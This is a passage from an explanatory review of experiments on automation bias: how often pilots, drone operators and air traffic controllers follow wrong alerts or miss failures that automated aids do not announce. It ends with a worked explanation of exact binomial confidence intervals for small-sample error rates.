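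These conversions also give a rough upper limit on how often students erred when the alert was wrong, which happened on 20 of the 80 events in each experiment. An accuracy of 83 per cent in the first experiment implies about 14 errors, and 95 per cent in the second implies about 4. If all these errors happened when the alert was wrong, students erred on about 70 per cent of its failures in the first experiment and 20 per cent in the second. The true rates must be lower if students also made errors when the alert was right. The calculation assumes that students did not favour answering "conflict" or "no conflict", and it combines missed conflicts with false alarms.

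The large improvement puzzled Wickens and Colcombe, because the second alert was only slightly better than the first at telling conflicts from other traffic. They suggest that slower responses gave students more time to see how the aircraft were moving. The two experiments also used different people, which may explain some of the gain. On this task, an alert that erred on the side of warning did less harm than one that missed more conflicts, but about half of the aircraft were real conflicts. Conflicts are much rarer on real flights, so a similarly cautious alert would be false far more often and pilots might begin to ignore it.

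### A fuel leak behind a failed computer

The NASA pool deliberately left out failures that develop slowly. *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop, 2014) tested ten two-pilot Airbus A330 crews on such a failure. The aircraft's fuel system normally runs with almost no help from the crew. On a simulated flight from Europe to the Caribbean, the automatic fuel management failed and hid a more serious fault, a leak of 1.5 kilograms per second.

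The crews knew from the briefing that one of the two fuel computers was out of service before departure. When the automation failed, they had an obvious explanation for trouble with the fuel system and had to manage the fuel themselves. The researchers set the leak at 5.4 tonnes an hour so that crews could notice the loss and still reach several airports, but the A330's many tanks and pipes made the cause hard to identify.

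A crew may see the fuel quantity fall but miss the leak because they blame the failed computer. Mohrmann and colleagues found that crews performed better when they had better technical knowledge of the fuel system and its diagnostic procedures, together with a suitable level of trust in the automation. They measured the quality of the crews' decisions, so their results do not give a miss rate. Their finding about knowledge agrees with Mumaw's explanation of the missed mode changes, because in both cases pilots need to know what the system should be doing to recognise that it is doing something else.

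## How often do drone operators follow wrong cues or miss silent failures?

An alert that monitors a drone's gauges lets the operator look elsewhere until it sounds. In the mid-2000s, researchers at the University of Illinois tested unreliable alerts of this kind on pilots and student pilots, not drone crews. Later experiments on related tasks tested students, other young adults and army cadets, so most of the error rates come from beginners.

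### An alert that misses failures or gives false alarms

*Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) describes two experiments with a simulated drone. Participants flew it through a series of mission legs, searched for targets and monitored its systems with help from a sound alert. They did worse at their other tasks when the alert missed more failures, and responded worse to real failures when it gave more false alarms.

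Wickens and colleagues repeated part of this work with an eye tracker and published the results in 2005, before the longer article appeared. Thirty-nine student pilots each flew nine mission legs after a practice leg. On the way to each target, they looked for small camouflaged targets. When they arrived, they circled, zoomed in with the camera and answered a question, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. Ten times during the session, a gauge showed a system failure, and the pilot had 30 seconds to report it before the screen flashed red and an alarm sounded. Some failures came while the pilot was only steering, and others while the pilot was inspecting a target.

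One group had no alert, and another had an alert that was always right. The third group's alert missed three of the ten failures and gave one false alarm. The fourth group's alert missed one failure and gave three false alarms. Pilots with an unreliable alert knew which kind of error to expect, but not how often.

When they were only steering, the pilots in every group detected every failure. The groups differed when the pilots were busy:

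| Alert | Failures missed while busy | Average response time while busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11.5 seconds |
| Always right | 0% | 4.8 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 42% | 14.8 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 58% | 23.3 seconds |

Busy pilots with either unreliable alert missed many more failures than pilots with no alert. But the groups were small, with only about 30 pilots in total, or seven or eight per group, judging by the published tests. The difference between 42 and 58 per cent is statistically significant only if the researchers had reason beforehand to rule out a difference in the other direction.

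### Reliance and compliance

Wickens and colleagues explained their results with Meyer's 2001 distinction between *reliance*, trusting the alert's silence, and *compliance*, obeying the alert when it sounds. Each can be too strong or too weak, which gives four possible mistakes:

| | Alert sounds | Alert is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Something has failed | Operator ignores a true alert (too little compliance) | Operator misses the failure: omission error (too much reliance) |
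| Nothing has failed | Operator acts on a false alarm: commission error (too much compliance) | Operator wastes attention on the gauges (too little reliance) |

The largest figure in the drone experiment, the 58 per cent of failures missed with the alert prone to false alarms, mostly reflects pilots not acting on correct alerts. That alert left only one failure per pilot unannounced. If five of the ten failures came during busy periods, pilots missed an average of 2.9 of those five, and the alert had announced at least 1.9 of the ones they missed. Automation bias cannot explain why a pilot would ignore a correct alert.

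Eye tracking showed that busy pilots with the perfect alert first looked at the gauges 4.5 seconds after it sounded. They then responded almost at once. With the alert prone to false alarms, they took 16 seconds to look and about seven more to decide whether the failure was real. Checking an alert is the standard advice for avoiding commission errors, but these pilots had only 30 seconds to do it. The researchers did not report how often pilots accepted a false alarm as a real failure, so the experiment gives no commission error rate.

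### How often did pilots miss the silent failures?

Busy pilots missed 42 per cent of failures with the other unreliable alert. This figure is closer to an omission error rate, but it combines announced and silent failures. Pilots presumably missed silent failures at least as often as announced ones, so their omission error rate while busy was probably at least 42 per cent, or at least 34 percentage points above the unaided pilots' miss rate.

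The omission error rate could have been much higher. Suppose five failures came during busy periods, including all three silent ones, and pilots caught every failure the alert announced. Missing 42 per cent of the five would mean missing 2.1 failures, all silent, which gives an omission error rate of 2.1/3, or 70 per cent.

These pilots were not complacent. While they were only steering, they spent 18.6 per cent of their looking time on the gauges, compared with 13.0 per cent for pilots without an alert and 5.7 per cent for those with a perfect one. But this was when every group caught every failure anyway. The extra checking did not protect them once a target demanded their attention, and it may have cost them something, since they found 61 per cent of the camouflaged targets while the pilots without an alert found 89 per cent. (With so few pilots, that trend could be due to chance.)

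Wickens and colleagues accepted that alerts that are right only 60 per cent of the time may seem unrealistic for equipment monitoring, but argued that automation that predicts uncertain events, such as conflicts between aircraft, might well do no better. They also cited earlier work suggesting that diagnostic aids stop being useful below a reliability of about 70 per cent.

### False alarms and silent failures counted separately

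Each student pilot encountered only three or four alert errors. To collect more, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, replaced the drone task with a simpler one and tested 32 undergraduates. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while checking whether the reading on one gauge was within an acceptable range, which changed on every trial. The researchers deliberately made the gauge reading hard to judge. Each student did 80 scored trials, half of which contained a failure.

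For one group, the alert announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. For a second group, it gave no false alarms but did not announce 32 of the 40 failures. Students in the first group reported a failure on 35 per cent of the false alarms, and those in the second missed 5 per cent of the silent failures. The first group had eight students and the second had seven (the researchers excluded one for poor tracking), so these rates amount to about 90 commission errors in 256 opportunities and 11 omission errors in 224.

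A group without an alert allows a rough comparison. Its accuracy score (*d′*) was 3.03. A person with that score and no preference for either answer would err on about 6 or 7 per cent of trials, whether or not there was a failure. Against that baseline, false alarms raised the error rate by about 28 percentage points, and the alert's silence did not raise it.

The 5 per cent is so low because students had little reason to rely on this alert. It missed four failures out of five, they knew it was prone to misses, and they saw on screen after every trial whether they had answered correctly. In W/PANES, the simplified flight task, the aid failed to announce only six of 100 events, and students missed 41 per cent of those. The tasks differed in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that people watch the gauges more when an aid often fails. The watchfulness also led to false reports. When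 nothing was wrong and the alert was silent, students whose alert was prone to misses still reported a failure on 18 per cent of trials, compared with 8 per cent for students whose alert was prone to false alarms.

A refusal to check the gauge is a less likely explanation for the commission errors. Students whose alert was prone to false alarms took about 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alert, four times as long as students whose alert was always right. Dixon and colleagues concluded that the slower students were double-checking the gauge before agreeing with the alert. If so, many of the 90 errors may have come from students who looked at a difficult gauge and misread it as the alert suggested.

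Dixon and colleagues also found that reliance and compliance are not independent. Students who received many false alarms tracked the target worse than students with a perfect alert, even on trials when the alert never sounded. If reliance and compliance were independent, false alarms would make people slower to believe an alert, but people could still ignore the gauge while the alert was silent. The students seem to have come to distrust the alert in general, even when it was silent. False alarms therefore did more harm overall than misses in the Illinois experiments, but student pilots with a cockpit traffic display did better with the alert that gave more false alarms and fewer misses.

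### Wrong advice about which target to engage

Military decision aids may recommend an attack as well as report a possible failure. In an experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) that tested such an aid, people chose the correct engagement 89 per cent of the time without the aid and 70 per cent when its recommendation was wrong.

Participants made the wrong decision 30 per cent of the time when the advice was wrong and 11 per cent of the time without advice. The difference of 19 percentage points is the excess error rate, not the share of wrong recommendations they followed.

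The commission error rate could be higher or lower than 19 per cent, because participants could be wrong without following the aid's recommendation. They had to pair the most dangerous of three enemy units on a map with the right one of six friendly artillery units, and the aid recommended one of the 18 possible pairs. With 30 wrong decisions per 100 wrong recommendations, the commission error rate would be 30 per cent if all 30 decisions matched the recommended pair, but 15 per cent if only 15 did and the rest were other wrong pairs. The excess error rate is 19 points in both cases. Accuracy alone therefore sets an upper limit of 30 per cent on the commission error rate, but isn't enough to calculate it.

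Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, used the same task with a larger sample. Each of the 100 participants, aged 18 to 28, completed 200 trials with an aid that was wrong on 40 of them, so there were 4,000 opportunities to follow wrong advice. Participants had ten seconds for each decision and could press a button to see the distances between the units. They were not drone operators, and neither this experiment nor the 2007 one involved flying a drone. The researchers chose them from 795 people because they had one of two genetic profiles expected to affect working memory and therefore the use of automated advice.

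| Participants' correct decisions | Low-enzyme group | High-enzyme group |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid, correct advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Aid, wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Across both groups, participants made the wrong decision on about 19 per cent of the trials with wrong advice, or roughly 760 times. Without the aid, they erred about 17 per cent of the time, so the excess was only about 2 points, compared with about 19 points in the 2007 experiment.

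That probably understates the harm, because everyone did the unaided trials first, then 50 trials with perfect advice, and only then received wrong advice. Practice may explain why the low-enzyme group did better with wrong advice than with none. Comparing the wrong-advice trials with the correct-advice trials avoids most of the practice problem and gives a gap of about 10 points, but that gap also includes the benefit of correct advice. The true excess for these participants was probably between 2 and 10 points, well below the 19 points of 2007.

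Both groups rarely pressed the information button to check the advice when it was correct, but when it was wrong, the low-enzyme group pressed the button more than twice as often as the high-enzyme group. Since nothing told them which advice was wrong, they must have noticed that something looked wrong on the map and then pressed the button to confirm it. A count of button presses would therefore partly measure how often people were already suspicious. Parasuraman and colleagues said the genetic finding needed confirmation in larger samples before anyone could use it to select operators.

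### Choosing between two uncrewed vehicles

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles (aircraft, ground vehicles or boats) should carry out a mission. The participants were students and local residents, averaging about 21 years old, whom the researchers describe as novices. An aid recommended one vehicle as Plan A and named the other as Plan B, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could detect the vehicle. Because there were only two options, anyone who chose wrongly after wrong advice had followed that advice, which is a commission error.

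The aid sometimes left out a hazard, such as a thunderstorm on one vehicle's path, or miscalculated a hazard's effect. The map and a list of alerts always showed the hazards correctly, so participants could find the error. They had 60 seconds per mission and learned after each one whether they had been right.

The aid was 90 per cent reliable for half of the participants. They rejected the wrong plan 65 to 67 per cent of the time and accepted it about a third of the time. The researchers counted the aid as unreliable whenever its information was inaccurate, even if its plan was still the best, so at most 12 of the 120 missions offered a wrong plan.

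Lack of time does not seem to explain the errors. With the more reliable aid, participants took an average of 14 seconds over their correct decisions, less than a quarter of the time available. Gegoff and colleagues suggest instead that people check a usually reliable aid less, but their evidence is mixed. Among participants who saw a detailed breakdown of the aid's calculations, those with the 90 per cent reliable aid rejected 65 per cent of wrong plans, while those with a 65 per cent reliable aid rejected 76 per cent. Reliability made no significant difference among participants who saw less detail, or across the whole experiment.

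The detailed breakdown helped people use good advice. The share of missions on which they both accepted a correct plan and judged the aid's information correctly rose from 88 to 94 per cent. The breakdown did not help them reject bad advice, although it showed which hazards the aid had included. A person who does not compare the breakdown with the map will not notice that the breakdown omits a hazard.

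The experiment doesn't show how many of these errors the aid caused, because no group chose without it. Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that real missions are more complex and that trained operators differ from novices in skill and motivation.

### Cadets, the public and wrong identifications

Military training might reduce such errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 West Point cadets tested in 2025 with 702 members of the public the researchers had tested in 2022. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations and did not take part as drone operators. The members of the public were aged 25 or under, came from nine countries and had attended university.

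Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify a pictured aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave their own answer first, then usually received advice that the experimenters said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the route-planning experiment with airline pilots, by contrast, the automatic suggestion came before the pilots had formed a view.

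The rates of 9.0 per cent for the public and 3.9 per cent for the cadets understate how often people switched to a wrong answer when the AI gave one. The researchers counted 143 such switches by the public and 20 by the cadets, then divided them by totals of 1,592 and 516 trials, which include trials on which the AI was right. A separate analysis of the wrong-advice trials alone gives error rates of 18.2 per cent for the public and 8.3 per cent for the cadets, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

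Even these rates may be too low. The totals of 1,592 and 516 are close to the number of all easier trials with AI advice, so they apparently include trials on which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Someone who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to it. If people's first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where the public got 52 per cent right and the cadets 77 per cent, then about 35 per cent of the public and 11 per cent of the cadets who started with the right answer would have abandoned it for wrong advice.

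The practice scores suggest another reason for the gap. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is little better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But practice accuracy did not significantly predict errors, and the cadets still erred less after the researchers adjusted for it. The groups also differed in nationality and test year, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of military training.

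Both cadets and the public changed their answers almost as often on a human analyst's advice as on an AI's. Across all the advice, right and wrong, cadets switched on 6.5 per cent of trials with the AI and 6.1 per cent with the human, and the public on 12.1 and 11.1 per cent. Whether the adviser had been thoroughly tested made a much bigger difference to cadets, who switched on 8.5 per cent of trials if it had and 4.6 per cent if it had not. Both groups seem to have been weighing advice in general, and would probably have followed a mistaken colleague almost as often as a mistaken AI.

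### The manoeuvre advice was for a ship

In the experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants steered a simplified ship left or right to avoid a collision while an aid called Caskade recommended a direction. They followed 56.6 per cent of its wrong recommendations and 75.3 per cent of its correct ones. The participants were psychology undergraduates working online on their own computers, and none were trained drone operators or ship's officers.

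The 56.6 per cent comes from the second of two experiments, in which 56 students each received eight wrong recommendations. In the first, 72 students each received four and followed 68 per cent of them, close to the 72 per cent of correct turn recommendations they followed. In an earlier experiment with Caskade, participants followed 85 per cent of wrong advice. They were not told, as the later participants were, that the aid took the rules for avoiding collisions at sea into account. This explanation may have helped people judge the advice, although each experiment tested different students.

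The gap between 56.6 and 75.3 per cent is partly due to the difficulty of the problems. Caskade was wrong on about 41 per cent of the hard problems and none of the easy ones, and students were less willing to follow it on hard problems even when it was right. They may therefore have followed wrong advice less often partly because they were more doubtful on hard problems in general, rather than because they noticed a particular error.

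The published figures are also inconsistent. Compliance with wrong advice was 45.9 per cent for left turns and 53.8 per cent for right turns, which cannot average to the reported total of 56.6 per cent. The rates for students who saw the aid's confidence in its advice (60.6 per cent) and those who did not (51.3 per cent) are consistent with that total. The data support only a rate somewhere between 46 and 57 per cent.

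Following the wrong advice may not have been dangerous. Students who followed it passed the other ship at an average distance of 56 to 58 pixels, compared with about 21 pixels for students who rejected it. Unless the published table has these figures reversed, following the advice was safer. The researchers called a recommendation wrong if it was not the best overall on safety, efficiency and the collision rules, so the commission errors include turns that kept the ships well apart.

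## How often do air traffic controllers miss conflicts or accept wrong resolutions?

A conflict probe may fail to warn that two aircraft are on course to come too close, report a conflict between aircraft that will pass safely, or propose a manoeuvre that does not resolve the conflict. A controller who misses the conflict in the first case makes an omission error, and one who acts on the probe in the other two cases makes a commission error. Research on licensed controllers has focused on probes that miss conflicts. The most detailed counts of how often people follow wrong advice come from novices, mostly students, judging pairs of aircraft on a simplified radar display.

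### A conflict that the probe did not report

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified ("full-performance level") controllers. The simulation followed a proposal called Free Flight, in which pilots would choose their own heading, altitude and speed and take the main responsibility for staying clear of each other. Controllers would manage the flow of traffic and step in only if two aircraft came closer than a set distance.

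In the first experiment the probe was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower workload with it than without it. In the second, the probe failed to report one conflict near the end of the session. Controllers were better at detecting the same conflict in another session without the probe. The abstract does not give the number of controllers who missed it.

The same controllers worked with and without the probe, so differences in skill between groups cannot explain the result. The difference in detection comes entirely from controllers who caught the conflict in one condition but missed it in the other. The NASA experiments with airline pilots had no such comparison, so this is some of the best evidence that automation can cause omission errors in professionals.

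The researchers also tracked the controllers' eyes. Those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less when working with the probe than without it. This suggests they missed the conflict because they were checking the traffic less. Some of the airline pilots in the Boeing 747-400 simulator, by contrast, looked straight at a wrong indication without noticing it.

The eye-tracking result is weaker evidence than the comparison between sessions, because the researchers did not control how much controllers looked at the aircraft. A controller who notices two aircraft converging will keep looking at them, so looking more could be a result of detecting the conflict as well as a cause.

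Free Flight may also have affected the miss rate, because controllers who are not primarily responsible for separation have less reason to search for conflicts than controllers do today. This was true with and without the probe, so it does not explain the difference between the two conditions, but it makes the rates harder to apply to control rooms today.

Some simulations of future control rooms go further and hide all traffic until the probe predicts a conflict. Controllers then have no way to catch a conflict that the probe misses. Missing one would not count as an omission error under the definition used for pilots, because no other display shows the problem. These simulations can measure how well controllers solve conflicts, but not how often they overlook conflicts that the probe fails to announce.

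### Missed conflicts or false alarms?

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, studied a mixture of the old and proposed systems, in which controllers had to keep some aircraft apart but were not responsible for others, which manoeuvred freely. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect.

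That fall does not establish an excess error rate, because that requires comparing performance with a failed aid and with no aid on the same conflict, as Metzger and Parasuraman did.

Controllers did slightly worse when the aid tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to give false alarms, but the difference was marginal. In the Illinois drone experiments, false alarms did more harm overall. False alarms affect controllers differently because they can often dismiss a false conflict by looking at two aircraft on a display already in front of them, while the drone pilots had to turn away from a target to check a gauge.

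Rovira and Parasuraman also found that after using an imperfect aid, controllers felt more confident that they could manage without it. Their trust ratings and eye movements to the freely manoeuvring aircraft did not differ. This does not contradict the 2005 eye-tracking result, which compared how much the controllers who missed the conflict looked at the radar display as a whole with and without the probe.

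Controllers have good reason to doubt conflict alerts in the field. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 alerts, almost all of those in eleven months of field data, to be false.

### Students who meet one silent failure

To study the first automation failure by itself, a research group at the University of Western Australia has run several experiments in which students do a simplified version of the controller's job and each encounter only one failure.

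In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023), students worked with automation that detected and resolved conflicts but missed one. The researchers varied students' expectations by telling them how reliable the automation would be. Students were more likely to detect the failure if it came when they expected low reliability. Their trust had been rising during the session as the automation kept working.

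A warning about reliability can evidently help if it comes at the right time, as the confidence display did for pilots in the icing study.

The automation reduced the students' workload, but they did no better at the tasks it left to them, and they felt less engaged. The aid in W/PANES had not improved students' tracking either.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 192 participants had a highlighter, a resolver or both. The highlighter marked conflicts and near-misses on the display for the participant to resolve, while the resolver dealt with conflicts automatically. Each participant encountered one failure, and the researchers reported miss rates relative to the group that had only the resolver.

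The differences are multiples of 1/48 after rounding, which fits four equal groups of 48. Since no miss rate can be below 0 or above 100 per cent, they also set limits on the rates themselves:

| Help provided | What failed | Difference in miss rate | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolver only | Resolver | (comparison group) | 8 to 58% |
| Both | Resolver only | −8 points | 0 to 50% |
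| Both | Both | +15 points | 23 to 73% |
| Highlighter only | Highlighter | +42 points | 50 to 100% |

At least half of the participants who had only the highlighter must therefore have missed the conflict it failed to mark, although both aircraft were visible on the display throughout. This is an omission error rate for a first failure. The experiment had no unaided group, so some of these participants might have missed the conflict even without the highlighter.

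The order of the results is surprising because researchers usually expect people to cope better with a failure when the automation does less of the job. Bowden and colleagues concluded that participants relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. People with only the highlighter also had to work on every marked pair, which may have left them less time to look at unmarked ones. When the resolver failed, participants who also had a working highlighter detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those with only the resolver. Their miss rate was 8 points lower, but that difference amounts to about four people and could easily be due to chance.

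### Six failures instead of one

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a very similar comparison, with more frequent failures and a different result. In it, 204 undergraduates each worked three half-hour sessions; half the students used a highlighter and half used a resolver. For each student, the automation handled 24 conflicts correctly and failed on six, giving 1,224 opportunities for error in total. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the six failures they resolved, but students with the resolver took 12.1 seconds longer when they did step in.

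The change most likely happened because students had learned from the first failure or two to look at unmarked aircraft. This would help most with the highlighter, where the first failure seems to have been very easy to miss. The students had also spent an hour judging pairs of aircraft without help before they began. The researchers paused the traffic every three minutes to ask questions and left the aircraft on the screen, so students may also have spotted some conflicts during the pauses.

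Griffiths and colleagues asked the students about workload, fatigue, trust and engagement to see whether their answers could predict who would miss the next failure. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving a conflict the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally resolved 70 per cent of these conflicts would resolve about 57 per cent after a one-point rise. Greater fatigue also lowered the odds, but by less.

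Students resolved more of the conflicts that the automation missed when their trust was above their own average, which is the opposite of what complacency would suggest. In the group's previous experiment, rising trust had made students slower to intervene. The researchers suggest that higher trust may reflect a better sense of when the automation will work. The two results conflict, so a trust rating is a poor basis for predicting omission errors.

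### Advice that is wrong about a pair of aircraft

When an aid labels two aircraft as safe although they are on course to conflict, the controller has received wrong information rather than no information. A controller who believes the label makes a commission error, even though the consequence, that nobody separates the aircraft, is the same as that of an omission error.

Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, tested both kinds of wrong label. Their 24 participants were psychology students and members of the public, with an average age of 22. Each trial showed two aircraft at the same altitude flying towards a crossing point, and participants had eight seconds to decide whether they would conflict, meaning pass within five nautical miles of each other. No pair was close to that limit,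 since conflicting aircraft would pass within 1.5 miles and safe ones at least 8.5 miles apart.

Each participant judged 1,200 pairs with advice and 1,200 without. The advice was wrong on one trial in ten, and these errors were split evenly between real conflicts and safe pairs. Each trial with wrong advice had a matching unaided trial with the same speeds and distances, rotated so that participants would not recognise it.

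| Advice | Correct with the aid | Correct on matched unaided trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 89% |
| Wrong | 73% | 89% |

There were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer after wrong advice was a commission error. This happened in 27 per cent of about 2,880 opportunities. Without advice, the same people were wrong on 11 per cent of the matching pairs, 16 percentage points less often. About four in ten of the commission errors would therefore probably have happened without the advice.

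The aid still improved accuracy overall. Weighting the two rows by how often the advice was right gives

0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1 × 0.73 ≈ 0.92,

compared with 0.89 for people alone and 0.90 for the aid alone. If people's accuracy in each row stayed the same, the benefit would disappear once the aid was right less than about 76 per cent of the time.

This count weights all mistakes equally, but the researchers paid a bonus that deducted nine times as much for accepting wrong advice as for any other error. A participant who always followed the aid would have gained 540 points from its correct advice and lost 540 on the rest, earning nothing. A participant with the average accuracies would have earned about 3.90 Australian dollars for 600 unaided trials and 3.10 for 600 with the aid. The aid therefore raised the number of correct answers but lowered the score, because it replaced errors that carried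 a small penalty with errors that carried a large one. In a control room, accepting a false "no conflict" is clearly worse than giving an unnecessary instruction, but the accuracy figures don't measure how much worse, so that remains a judgement.

Participants did not know the exact weights, but the instructions told them that accepting wrong advice carried a much larger penalty than rejecting correct advice. The 27 per cent might have been higher without that incentive.

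### Did participants weigh the advice or obey it?

People took 2.48 seconds to answer correctly when the advice was wrong, compared with 2.02 seconds on the matching unaided trials. Correct advice did not make them faster; they took 2.08 seconds with it and 2.03 without.

Strickland and colleagues explained this with a model that treats a decision as a race. As a person looks at the aircraft, evidence builds up separately for "conflict" and "no conflict", and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. Advice could speed up the answer it recommends (*excitation*) or slow down the other answer (*inhibition*).

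Suppose, in a simplified version without random variation, that the right answer needs 100 units of evidence and gains 50 a second, so it takes two seconds. If wrong advice slows it to 40 units a second, it takes two and a half seconds, and the wrong answer has more time to be reached first. When the advice is right, slowing the wrong answer makes errors rarer but does not make the right answer any faster. This matches the observed times. In the full model, inhibition was much stronger than excitation.

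The distinction between excitation and inhibition matters for explaining automation bias. With enough excitation, advice could trigger an answer before the person had taken in anything about the aircraft, so the advice would replace checking. Inhibition cannot do this, because the recommended answer still needs evidence from the display. These participants seem to have looked at the aircraft and let the advice tip the decision, whereas Skitka had favoured the explanation that people do not look at the other information.

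Both accounts could be right for different tasks. Strickland's display showed only two aircraft, directly beside the advice, and the bonus scheme penalized blind acceptance. A controller with fifteen aircraft on the radar has to search the display before having any evidence to weigh. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that their task involved no search and that people might follow an aid more directly if it performed better than they did or if accepting its errors had minor consequences.

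People who gained most from correct advice also lost most from wrong advice, with a correlation of 0.79. Someone who gives the aid more weight will naturally gain and lose more. Training people to give it less weight would therefore reduce commission errors, but would also lose some correct decisions unless they learned to recognise when the aid was likely to be wrong.

Loft and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, repeated the task with aids of different reliability. Participants again made more errors with wrong advice than with no advice. How directly the advice drove a person's answers was related to their trust in the aid, which the paper presents as a possible way for trust to affect decisions. The 2021 experiment found no significant link with trust, but with 24 participants and a strict test, it could easily have missed a moderate one.

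### Resolutions that do not work

An experimenter can calculate whether a conflict exists, but there is usually more than one right way to resolve it. A controller can turn either aircraft, change its altitude or alter its speed, and two good controllers may choose differently. To count commission errors, an experimenter therefore needs advice that is clearly wrong, such as a climb into the path of a third aircraft.

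Acceptance rates alone can be misleading. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) investigated whether controllers accept automated solutions more readily when these match their own way of solving conflicts. A controller who rejects an unfamiliar but safe solution has not caught an error, and one who accepts a familiar solution may have judged it correctly. Advice would be dangerous if it resembled the controller's usual solution but did not suit the traffic that day.

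Researchers already knew that imperfect conflict alerts cause problems, but it was much less clear whether the same problems arise when one system both detects conflicts and advises how to resolve them. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control* tested this in an experiment with 24 participants. A proposed resolution could help the controller by giving two specific aircraft to check, but it could also hurt by offering a finished answer before the controller has thought about the problem, as the route planner did for airline pilots.

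Some newer tools resolve conflicts themselves. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (2026) describes a 24-minute simulation with more than fifteen aircraft in the sector at any time and up to three conflicts at once. A "conflict solver" made small changes to the speed of conflicting aircraft. Participants worked for eight minutes with a high level of automation, eight with ordinary tools, and eight with the high level again but with malfunctions.

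When a tool acts without the controller's approval, the controller has to notice that the tool has failed, so the error is more like a missed conflict than a decision to accept a wrong resolution. The effect of the malfunctions is also hard to isolate because the phases came in a fixed order. When the malfunctions began, participants had already been working for sixteen minutes and had just spent a period doing more of the job themselves.

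### How far do the students' results apply to licensed controllers?

The licensed controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study were worse at detecting a conflict with a failed probe than with no probe. The students in Strickland's study likewise judged pairs of aircraft less accurately with wrong advice than with no advice. Experienced controllers evidently still make omission errors.

The size of the effect could be quite different for working controllers. Without help, Strickland's participants were wrong about one pair of aircraft in nine, although every pair was clearly safe or clearly in conflict. Experienced controllers would presumably do better, and people who can judge a pair confidently have less need of advice. Controllers can also return to a doubtful pair later, whereas the participants had to answer within eight seconds. But controllers whose probe almost never misses a conflict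 lack the reminders that participants got from an aid that failed every tenth time and from feedback after every mistake.

Very few studies count commission errors by licensed controllers. In Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment, the automation failed only once, by missing a conflict, so controllers could make only omission errors. Rovira and Parasuraman included false alarms, but their summary covers overall performance, not how often controllers acted on a false alarm. Westin studied whether controllers accepted advice that suited their own style. The 27 per cent from Strickland's experiment is a rate for novices judging one pair of aircraft at a time, and these studies give no corresponding figure for licensed controllers who receive a wrong resolution in busy traffic.

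## What error probabilities do these counts support?

The rate at which pilots follow false alerts is easy to calculate from the experiments' counts, but the margin of uncertainty is wide because most of the experiments with professionals were small. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues point out in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* that even a well-designed simulator study may involve only 8 to 10 pilots. They consider that number often sufficient to evaluate routine performance, but too small to show how pilots respond to off-nominal events.

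### The exact binomial interval

Suppose that *n* pilots each meet one false alert and *x* of them follow it. The observed rate is *x*/*n*, but many true rates could have produced the same result. The *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the true rate were at the lower limit, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of *x* or more errors, and if it were at the upper limit, there would be the same chance of *x* or fewer. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95 per cent of experiments.

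In the 1992 checklist experiment, three of the four crews with the automatic checklist shut down an engine. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of three or more shutdowns among four crews is

4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴,

which equals 0.025 when *p* is about 0.19. The chance of three or fewer is 1 − *p*⁴, which equals 0.025 when *p* is about 0.99. The interval around the well-known 75 per cent therefore runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. For the paper checklist, with one crew in four, it runs from about 1 to 81 per cent, so the two overlap over most of their length.

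The calculation is simpler when every pilot errs. If each pilot errs with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* err is *pⁿ*, so the lower limit of the 95 per cent interval is 0.025^(1/*n*). For 20 pilots this is about 0.83, so 20 errors out of 20 are compatible with one pilot in six resisting the alert. For the roughly 24 airline pilots who saw the false fire message in 1998, the lower limit is about 0.86. The figure of 100 per cent correctly describes what those pilots did, but it does not mean that the next pilot is certain to do the same. Aviation Today, however, wrote that "virtually all" of them shut down the engine. If one of the 24 did not, the interval would be 79 to 99.9 per cent.

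The same formula in reverse gives an upper limit on the error probability when nobody in a test errs. If ten pilots try a new display and none is misled, the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or 31 per cent. A manufacturer could not conclude from this test that the display rarely misleads pilots.

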